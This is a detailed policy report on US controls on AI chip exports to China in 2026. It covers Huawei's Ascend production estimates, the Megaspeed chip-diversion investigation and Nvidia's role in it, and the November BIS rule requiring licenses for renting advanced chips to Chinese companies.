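Wafer capacity may also limit Huawei's output. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. But in November 2026 Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was operating at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The 98% figure may include production lines for older kinds of chip, so it doesn't show whether SMIC or the memory suppliers are holding Huawei back.

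### How many chips Huawei will make

Huawei's reported targets for 2026 have grown. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 910C chips, roughly double the previous output, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* notes that Huawei's projections included inventory and relied on its own yield estimates. In March 2026 two insiders told Reuters that Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of its new 950PR chips that year, with full-scale shipments in the second half. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, gives prices of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan per card, depending on the memory.

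Epoch AI's median estimate for all Ascend chips in 2026 is 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025. The estimate is only partly independent of Huawei's plan, because half of it, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from press reports of that plan. Epoch AI used the figure after checking that CXMT could plausibly supply the memory. For the other half, Epoch AI calculated that the available HBM could support 430,000 910Cs, mostly from the stockpile, and 320,000 950DTs, of which 80,000 depend on a guess about smuggled memory that Epoch AI calls highly speculative. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center, half of the estimated supply of that chip.

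Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Wu in the Financial Times story *Sources*. As a rough check, dividing that by 1.5 million chips gives about $8,000 per chip, which is within the range of prices reported in March.

### Huawei's chips beside the approved American ones

The TPP measure makes it possible to compare this output with the American chips that BIS had approved for China by May. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H200. The total for Huawei's planned 950PRs is therefore:

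750,000 chips × 8,000 TPP = 6.0 billion TPP

If all the approved American chips were H200s, their total would be:

879,868 chips × 15,832 TPP = 13.93 billion TPP

The planned 950PRs thus come to 43% of the approved chips. Adding Huawei's other models closes the gap:

| Chips | Number | TPP per chip | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 8,000 | 6.00 billion |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 8,000 | 2.56 billion |
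| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about 12,500 | 5.37 billion |
| All Huawei chips, 2026 | 1,500,000 | | 13.93 billion |
| Approved American chips | 879,868 | 15,832 | 13.93 billion |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total production for the year at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same TPP as the H200. The figure for the 910C is calculated from that total. If Nvidia and AMD had used their licenses in full, China would have received about as much processing power as Huawei's entire production for the year. The near-exact match is a coincidence, and the Huawei estimate is much less certain than the table's decimals suggest.

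But the approved chips may never ship. Nvidia has halted its licensed sales. The roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips it sold in its third quarter come to at most 1.5 billion TPP. If Huawei meets its plan, the 950PR alone will have added about four times as much.

The comparison favors Nvidia more on memory bandwidth than on TPP. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4.8 for the H200. Together, the planned 950PRs would have 28% of the total memory bandwidth of the approved chips.

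Software also widens Nvidia's lead. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has made the 950 easier to program for developers used to CUDA, and the customers who tested it were reportedly much happier than with earlier chips.

Networking is Huawei's best area. It plans to ship systems that link 8,192 chips this year, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. But every chip in an Nvidia rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while in Huawei's largest systems the speed depends on how far apart the chips are. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this reduces performance.

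### Would China have done this anyway?

Huang's critics reply that China would pursue chip independence whatever Washington did. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first general controls on AI chips, and its refusal of the H200 fits a policy of importing only what Chinese factories cannot yet make. The controls seem to have affected Chinese companies more than the state, since companies had less reason to give up better foreign chips. Kok and colleagues write that November's new limits on rented chips are making domestic hardware a priority for Chinese firms rather than a back-up plan.

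On this reading, Nvidia is partly right about demand for Huawei's chips, but it overlooks supply. The controls on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while the controls on memory and lithography machines limit how many it can serve. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. As long as Huawei sells everything it can make, an H200 that enters China mostly adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

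The case for selling therefore depends on longer-term effects. Competition from Nvidia might hold down Huawei's prices and leave it less money to invest. Huawei would also have fewer customers to help improve its software, a process that Epoch AI considers still at an early stage.

More evidence could help decide between the two views. If the controls are driving China's independence, investment in Chinese chip and memory plants should have risen faster than its earlier trend after each American restriction, and Beijing should become more willing to import chips when American supply looks dependable. If China wants independence regardless, it should restrict Nvidia further as Huawei's output grows, even where Washington permits the sale. The H200 episode favors the second view, but it was a poor test of how Beijing would treat a reliable supplier, because Washington had permitted the sales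 for less than a year, after the reversals over the H20.

The RTX PRO 5500 may provide a better test of China's priorities. Nvidia plans to start commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027, and Chinese companies want the card mainly for inference, which Beijing has tried to reserve for domestic chips. A refusal would suggest that China puts self-sufficiency ahead of relieving its shortage. Approval would be harder to interpret until Huawei can meet demand, because Beijing might allow the cards only for as long as it needs them.

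## Megaspeed and chips diverted through third countries

Chinese companies that cannot import enough Nvidia chips can use them through data centers in other countries. The largest public case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia systems and rented out their computing power. Its internal records describe about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025, many with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed also helped send chips into China illegally, but have announced no charges against it.

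### How chips reach Chinese users

Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell and Super Micro to build its chips into servers. These companies sell the servers to data center operators directly or through intermediaries, as Fortune (2025) explains. Each resale puts another company between Nvidia and the final user, and chips are much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's sales figures also don't show where the chips went. Its revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two fiscal years, Fortune reported, but Nvidia assigns revenue by the customer's billing location, so a company billed in Singapore can receive its servers in Malaysia.

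From there, someone may divert the servers to China, which breaks US law, or the servers may stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses them over a network. The second arrangement was generally legal before November 19, 2026. But as The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* points out, it could be unlawful if the data center company was acting on behalf of a Chinese one, because the license requirement also covers Chinese companies abroad. Investigators therefore have to establish who the real buyer was as well as where the servers are.

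BIS had little chance to review sales to Singapore and Malaysia in advance, because most involved no license application until the five-country license requirement took effect in November. It had to spot suspicious purchases afterwards and ask the local government to help with an inspection. Singapore has said that it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", although it does act against fraud and breaches of its own laws, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Inspectors can count the servers in a data center on the day they visit, but the count doesn't show who uses them remotely or where they will be in six months.

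### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in March 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Alice Huang, who founded the company, is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

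A supplier could have learned little from public filings about who ran Megaspeed. They list two Singapore citizens as the only officers of the company and its parent, Swiftdata. Alice Huang left as managing director in late 2023, according to press reports, but American investigators still described her as chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025. Megaspeed's accounts were also unusual. Its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, while its cash flow statement showed less than $1 million going to investment. Suppliers, lenders or customers must have financed most of the equipment.

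The records that Reuters reviewed show what some of it was. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a California supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist:

| Equipment | Units ordered | Recorded price | Estimated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 Blackwell systems | 249 | $940 million | 17,900 |
| H100 servers | 3,450 | $843 million | 27,600 |
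| H200 servers | 3,066 | $746 million | 24,500 |
| Total | 6,765 | $2.53 billion | 70,000 |

The estimates assume 72 chips in each Blackwell system and eight in each of the other servers, which are Nvidia's standard configurations. The Blackwell price includes $136 million for additional components.

Two figures in the records connect these orders to Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. One H200 order was for 2,248 servers, and an agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. Another agreement with Apex, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the 249 Blackwell systems were meant to supply it, each would have to provide:

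44,820 petaflops ÷ 249 systems = 180 petaflops per system

That is the speed of a 72-chip GB300 system in dense 16-bit calculations. It is unlikely that both matches are coincidences, so Megaspeed probably ordered this equipment to fill specific Alibaba contracts.

Apex may also have provided much of the money. Two entries from March 2025 describe deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, or about $3.5 million per unit. The 249 Blackwell systems cost Megaspeed about $3.8 million each, including additional components. A customer that deposits nearly the full price of the hardware looks less like an ordinary renter, although the deposits were refundable and Megaspeed would still own the machines. No court has ruled on whether this amounts to buying on Alibaba's behalf.

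None of this establishes that the chips entered China. Reuters could not determine which orders suppliers filled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the licenses that some sales may have required. The New York Times had earlier traced Megaspeed's chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely. Bloomberg's report comes closest to showing physical diversion. It describes two Chinese firms installing Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Washington has not licensed Nvidia's Blackwell data center chips for China, so their presence there would point to a violation by someone, but the link to Huang does not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed.

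### Two years of investigation

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In October 2025 Singapore's police announced their own investigation into suspected breaches of domestic law, and it was still open a year later.

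Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. When the New York Times investigation appeared, Nvidia said there was no evidence of diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Nvidia also denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. The agreements with Alibaba's subsidiary make the denial of ties hard to accept, at least if "ties" includes customers.

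The "no sell" list may not have stopped Megaspeed's purchases. The order for the 249 Blackwell systems is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia added Megaspeed to the list. Megaspeed placed the order with Aivres, not Nvidia, so the ban could work only if server makers applied it too. Aivres may never have delivered the systems. Megaspeed was still planning to expand after the inspection. An August 2025 entry outlines a proposed $781 million deal for a 100-megawatt data center in Malaysia.

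BIS waited until November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the inspection, to use its strongest tool and move to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any took place. A listing requires less proof than a prosecution, which makes the delay harder to explain. Officials sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting the target of a criminal case, but Megaspeed had known of the investigation since at least June 2025.

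The rule lists seven companies, including Apex. By May 2026 BIS had approved chip sales to Alibaba in China on applications that rated the risk of diversion as "low". Six months later it found a significant risk that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would divert such chips. The listing does not cover the parent company, and BIS may have had different information about the two.

### Nvidia's contact with the investigators

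In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents investigating Megaspeed and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this account from The New York Times.

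The government's joint statement describes the handover to the Justice Department as the next step after the inspection and does not mention the emails. The two accounts are compatible on the order of events but suggest different causes. If the Times' sources are right, Commerce paused because Justice wanted to protect the case, rather than dropping it at Nvidia's request. Still, it is unusual for a supplier to approach the agents investigating one of its largest customers with the approval of the official in charge.

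In a November 19 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked whether the department had let a company "financially and personally linked to the Trump administration" interfere with enforcement, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). They requested answers and documents by December 1. A BIS spokesperson said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book." Nvidia replied that, as an American company, it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

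House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment firm Lutnick ran before he joined the government, citing reports that he had blocked Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List. They noted that the firm, now under his family's control, had reportedly held more than $1.3 billion of Nvidia stock when he took office. It sold about half of its holding between September 2025 and March 2026. The letter presents the conflict of interest as a question, and its evidence that Lutnick obstructed the listing comes from press accounts of what Treasury Secretary Bessent and other officials said. On December 2 Representative Zoe Lofgren asked Commerce's inspector general to investigate the administration's conflicts of interest involving Nvidia (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026).

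Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also asked Nvidia and the Commerce Department for briefings on Megaspeed, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*.

### Huang's resignation and return

The case became a political crisis in November because Jensen Huang admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, by then a former Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her over such links. On November 12, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director.

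On November 23, Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive after eleven days out of the post. It said that senior US officials had given the board input and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Commerce published the Megaspeed listing within hours (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). The board's own investigation into the alleged intelligence effort continues. Nvidia has also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and begun looking for its first chief compliance officer.

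House investigators interviewed Huang and Teter in private between December 1 and 3. The public knows what they said mainly through the two parties' summaries, which EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) describes. According to Meeks, Huang said Teter had final responsibility for export rules and customer screening, while Teter called compliance the work of "a group of people". According to the Republican summary, Huang could not recall how much Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made. If both summaries are accurate, neither man could clearly say who at Nvidia was supposed to vet Megaspeed, its largest customer in the region.

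### What prosecutors have brought to court

Prosecutors have had more success with smaller cases. According to the joint statement, they have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In one American case, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology reseller over an alleged $300 million scheme to smuggle servers, according to a headline linked in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026).

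A case in Singapore shows how another country can act against chip diversion without enforcing American law. In February 2025 police and customs officers arrested two Singaporeans and a Chinese national over exports of servers worth more than $390 million, which prosecutors suspect contained Nvidia chips. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* reports that the charge is fraud. Prosecutors must therefore prove deception, but not that the exports violated US rules. Singapore's government said that an anonymous tip, not a request from Washington, prompted the investigation.

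These prosecutions are a poor measure of how much diversion BIS prevents. The joint statement also claims an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties over the Biden administration, but a few large settlements can produce that. CSIS, a Washington research institute, found in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that six of the year's first seven export enforcement actions stemmed from Entity List violations, while BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. Smuggling networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so an unchanged list covers fewer of them each month.

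### How many chips have reached China

The published totals for Megaspeed range from about $2 billion to $13.3 billion because they cover different things. The lowest is the New York Times' estimate of what the company spent on Nvidia hardware, which is close to the $2.53 billion of orders in the table. A Fortune investigation cited by House Judiciary Committee Democrats put the value of the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed moved to Chinese companies at $7.5 billion. At the table's average of about $36,000 per chip, that would be roughly 208,000 chips, but some or all of them may have stayed in Southeast Asia for remote use. The $13.3 billion includes loans, data center leases, overlapping transactions and at least $3.6 billion in refundable deposits, so it is not a measure of chips.

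For China as a whole, SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, and a Blackwell chip in a large system about 1.9 kilowatts:

1.5 million kilowatts ÷ 1.9 = about 790,000 chips
1.5 million kilowatts ÷ 1.3 = about 1.15 million chips

That is similar to the number of chips BIS had licensed for China by May 2026, and at least eleven times the 70,000 chips in Megaspeed's largest recorded orders. If the estimate covers whole data centers, cooling would use part of the power and the count would be lower.

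Some of the restricted chips now running in China may have been bought legally before the US banned their sale. DeepSeek, for instance, says it obtained its A100 and H800 chips before the US cut off sales of each model. A count of all restricted chips running in China is therefore an upper limit on the number smuggled, unless it excludes legal purchases.

Nvidia has publicly put diversion much closer to zero. But according to Meeks, Huang acknowledged under oath in December that some diverted chips had reached China, though EconoTimes notes that he did not necessarily mean Nvidia's. The company's earlier denials are more credible the harder it looked for diverted chips. In 2024, Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, and it has since outlined software and an intelligence team to monitor its supply chain. But Meeks said that Teter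 knew of no checks on H200s after they were shipped to China, even though those sales were licensed and the buyers were known.

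## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that sellers had needed a license since November 2023 to deliver such chips to a company headquartered in China, even at an address in another country. But a Malaysian data center could generally buy the same chips without a license and rent them to that company, because the chips stayed in Malaysia and belonged to the data center.

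This gap came from BIS's own reading of its regulations. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through a grid or a cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreign user of a program on an American server received no export, as long as the user could not download the program and got no code, license key or controlled technology.

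Renting chips to Chinese companies became a large business. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). BIS had not restricted these services in May, when it confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad required a license. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

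### How section 744.24 works

The November rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. "Significant" means an aggregate TPP, summed across the chips involved, of more than 12 million. The section covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

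The rule's license requirement applies to the chip, not to the rental contract, so AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) simplifies when it describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. In Wiley's reading, BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not abandoned it.

The seller's knowledge is assessed at the time of each transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a server maker selling to a Malaysian operator has to ask who the operator's tenants are and who owns them. BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. The control also covers indirect access, so it still applies if a Chinese laboratory rents through a broker in Singapore.

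A chip can come under the control years after its sale. For example, an operator might buy chips to serve local banks and later rent them to a Chinese laboratory. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so the operator may be making a transfer without moving the chips. If the new service exceeds the threshold, the operator needs a license before providing it. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including someone who had no part in the original sale.

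BIS also restricted the *de minimis* exemption, which ordinarily leaves a foreign-made product outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a small share of its value, usually 25%. Under section 744.24, a company cannot use this exemption when it knows about a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain. Few servers would have qualified anyway, because AI chips usually account for most of a server's price.

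BIS will review applications case by case. On paper, this treats renting more leniently than buying, because in January BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that want to buy such chips outside China.

### A worked example

Take a Malaysian operator that already owns H200s and starts renting some to a Chinese laboratory after November 19. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

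The operator can therefore rent out up to 757 H200s without a license under section 744.24. H200 servers normally hold eight chips, so the 95th server would exceed the limit. With Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the operator would need a license starting at 334 chips.

Now suppose that the operator provides 500 H200s at one site and adds B200s at a second. Whether it must add the two together depends on whether the sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If they are linked, the 114th B200 triggers the requirement:

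| Chips rented to the Chinese laboratory | Aggregate TPP | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H200s at one site | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 H200s at one site | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| 334 B200s at one site | 12,024,000 | Yes |
| 500 H200s and 113 B200s at linked sites | 11,984,000 | No |
| 500 H200s and 114 B200s at linked sites | 12,020,000 | Yes |
| 500 H200s and 114 B200s at unlinked sites | 7,916,000 and 4,104,000 | No |

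The last two rows involve the same chips and the same customer, so an operator has an incentive to keep its sites separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. It also lists the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for comments to BIS.

BIS's explanation of the rule also leaves unclear whether operators should count their Chinese tenants together or separately. It refers in one place to computing power for "companies" based in the restricted countries and in another to power for "an entity" based there. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H200s each would be under the limit separately but over it together, so a cautious operator would add them up.

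The threshold is low by industry standards. The 758 H200s needed to reach it would cost about $19 million to $23 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each, and would draw roughly one megawatt, including their share of the servers' power. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. The Megaspeed agreement for 2,248 computing modules would be about 24 times the threshold if each module was an eight-chip H200 server.

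AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training models in China and running them overseas. Section 744.24 covers running models as well as training them, so the shift would not by itself avoid the license requirement. But running a finished model is easier to divide among sites, because separate groups of a few hundred chips can each answer users' questions, while training a large model requires thousands of chips in constant communication. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators and serve customers from all of them, provided the sites were not linked. BIS would then have to decide whether the customer's software had linked the sites by spreading requests across them.

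### Licenses for five countries

Under the second control, sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the chips are for an American company. The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply to this control. The operator in the example owned its H200s before November 19, but it would need a license to buy even one more.

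The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. But the rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, formally ending an unenforced license requirement for much of the world. Countries that needed licenses before the AI Diffusion Rule, including those in Country Group D:5, still need them.

BIS says it chose the five because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Trade statistics offer some evidence of this for Malaysia and Indonesia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The servers that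 came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is too high for ordinary servers and close to the price of a server full of AI chips.

Nanos and colleagues call smuggling "undeniable" on this evidence. The prices suggest that many of the machines contained AI chips, but customs categories also include ordinary servers and do not show which chips were inside or whether someone had a license. They also believe that the largest source of such chips is reexports from the United States. If they are right, the five-country requirement does not change the rules for the main route, since those exports were already subject to American controls if bound for China.

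BIS also wants other governments to help. It says it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements, a lower status in the export control system, or Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. Singapore has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so an American official could conclude that it tolerates evasion even if it prosecutes every fraud it finds under its own law.

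### Exemptions

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license to receive chips in the five countries. Their suppliers must report the shipments, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so a shipment to an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license if the company knows it will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

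The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. A Malaysian operator has to apply for each purchase and wait, while an American operator in Malaysia only has to ensure the reporting is done. The security argument for this difference is that Washington can more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States. The difference also means that a rule against Chinese access will steer business in Southeast Asia toward American firms, whether or not its drafters intended that.

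Section 744.24 exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exemption should help Chinese internet companies that rent chips abroad to serve customers outside China.

This exemption will be hard to enforce, since the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model. A data center operator knows how much computing power a tenant rents but not necessarily what the tenant does with it. Many customers would object to inspections, so the operator may have little to rely on beyond a contract and the customer's word. Morrison Foerster also says that the exemption's interaction with the deadline for existing services needs examination.

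A smaller part of the rule covers companies that make and package chips. An earlier regulation on foundries required them to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer is approved or authorized. They could overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by showing that a chip is too simple to qualify. BIS has removed some of these options, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The aim is to stop companies in restricted countries from having their own AI chips made in advanced factories elsewhere.

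### The deadlines

The rule has several start and end dates, and news reports have mixed them up. Data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies get 90 days to obtain licenses. A seller with an unshipped order needed a license immediately if either new requirement applied. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to obtain licenses.

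| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect. New shipments and changes of use need any required license from this day. |
| December 21, 2026 | Qualifying shipments that were already on their way on November 19 must arrive. |
| January 19, 2027 | The public comment period closes. |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that were already serving large Chinese customers must have a license to continue. |

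The new restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data center can be anywhere outside the United States. The rule's whole purpose is to cover data centers outside China, since selling the chips to one in China already required a license. Johnson also wrongly describes the restriction as limited to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes.

Operators must have a license by February 17, so applying by then is not enough. They cannot control how quickly BIS decides, and Nvidia says the review of its H200 sales to China took more than half a year. An operator that applied the day the rule came out could still be waiting at the deadline.

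The penalty for missing this deadline is also unusual. BIS says that data centers without a license will "face future export restrictions", rather than that they will be breaking the law. This is probably because of how a transfer is defined. A data center that starts a large rental to a Chinese company after November 19 changes the use of its chips, which requires a license. If it only continues an old rental, the use doesn't change, so there may be no export, reexport or transfer for BIS to license. But BIS can clearly restrict the operator's next purchase, which is a serious threat to a company that must buy new chips every year or two to stay in business.

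### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

Besides setting rules for the future, BIS made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators that thought their business was lawful now have to consider whether the government might investigate what they did before November.

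The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give them a good defense. Wiley concludes from these opinions that American export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. Parekh goes further, calling Nvidia's Malaysian route "legal by design" and saying that the US government chose this system for good reasons. BIS's own actions also support the defense. When it issued guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies in May 2026, it did not tell data centers to cut off Chinese users, and it would have had little need for section 744.24 if large rentals had already required a license.

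The government responds that the new section is "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS describes the older rule as requiring a license for chips supplied "for" companies based in China, not just to them. On this reading, a data center may have needed a license if it bought chips at a Chinese customer's request, with the customer's money and for the customer's exclusive use, even though the data center kept legal ownership. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that a license might be necessary when someone uses rented chips to train a model for a Chinese military intelligence or weapons program.

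Senator Cantwell's complaint that Commerce already had the authority to stop such rentals is a separate point. ECRA may have allowed BIS to write a rule like this years ago, but customers and data centers could not have violated it before BIS wrote it.

Renting to a Chinese company was therefore probably legal when the operator had bought the chips for many customers. The law is much less clear when an operator built capacity for one Chinese tenant with that tenant's deposits, as in some of Megaspeed's agreements. Prosecutors would also have to show what the operator knew, and BIS's published opinions would make it harder to prove that it knew it was doing wrong.

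### The industry's response

Companies reacted within days, and some went further than the rule requires. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship servers already on order. The rule allows suppliers to apply for licenses, and to keep supplying American companies in those countries without one. But a complete halt is simpler for a supplier that is not yet confident it knows its customers well enough, and Nvidia had particular reason for caution while Congress was investigating its dealings with Megaspeed.

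Nanos and colleagues add that some operators that had taken on Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that lenders have paused financing for such projects. Selling may be difficult because even a sale from one Malaysian company to another is a transfer within Malaysia, which now needs a license. American cloud companies are the easiest buyers because of the exemption for companies with US headquarters, and they can expect a discount from a seller with loans to repay.

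SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business as delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. This is more than five times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China in its best quarter, but the two figures are not directly comparable because cloud contracts often run for several years. Only the cancellations are clearly lost business, since a project waiting for a license may go ahead in the spring. Some customers and banks may also have pulled back because of the Megaspeed affair, which became a crisis the week before BIS announced the rule.

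SemiAnalysis published the number about two weeks after the rule took effect, before BIS could have decided many applications, so it is best read as a measure of the initial shock. If BIS grants licenses quickly, much of the business could return. If it takes as long as it did with the H200, operators may have to find other customers for chips that lose value every month.

Chipmakers object that the rule closes a market that was still open to them. Nvidia had halted its licensed sales to China, but it could still sell to data centers elsewhere that served Chinese customers. These sales had a strategic advantage over direct exports, because the chips stayed outside China and an operator could shut off access if the US government asked. A Chinese laboratory that loses its rented chips in Malaysia may turn to Huawei, or to smuggled Nvidia chips over which the United States has no influence.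 But a laboratory can take its finished model back to China, so cutting off its access later would not undo the training it had already done.

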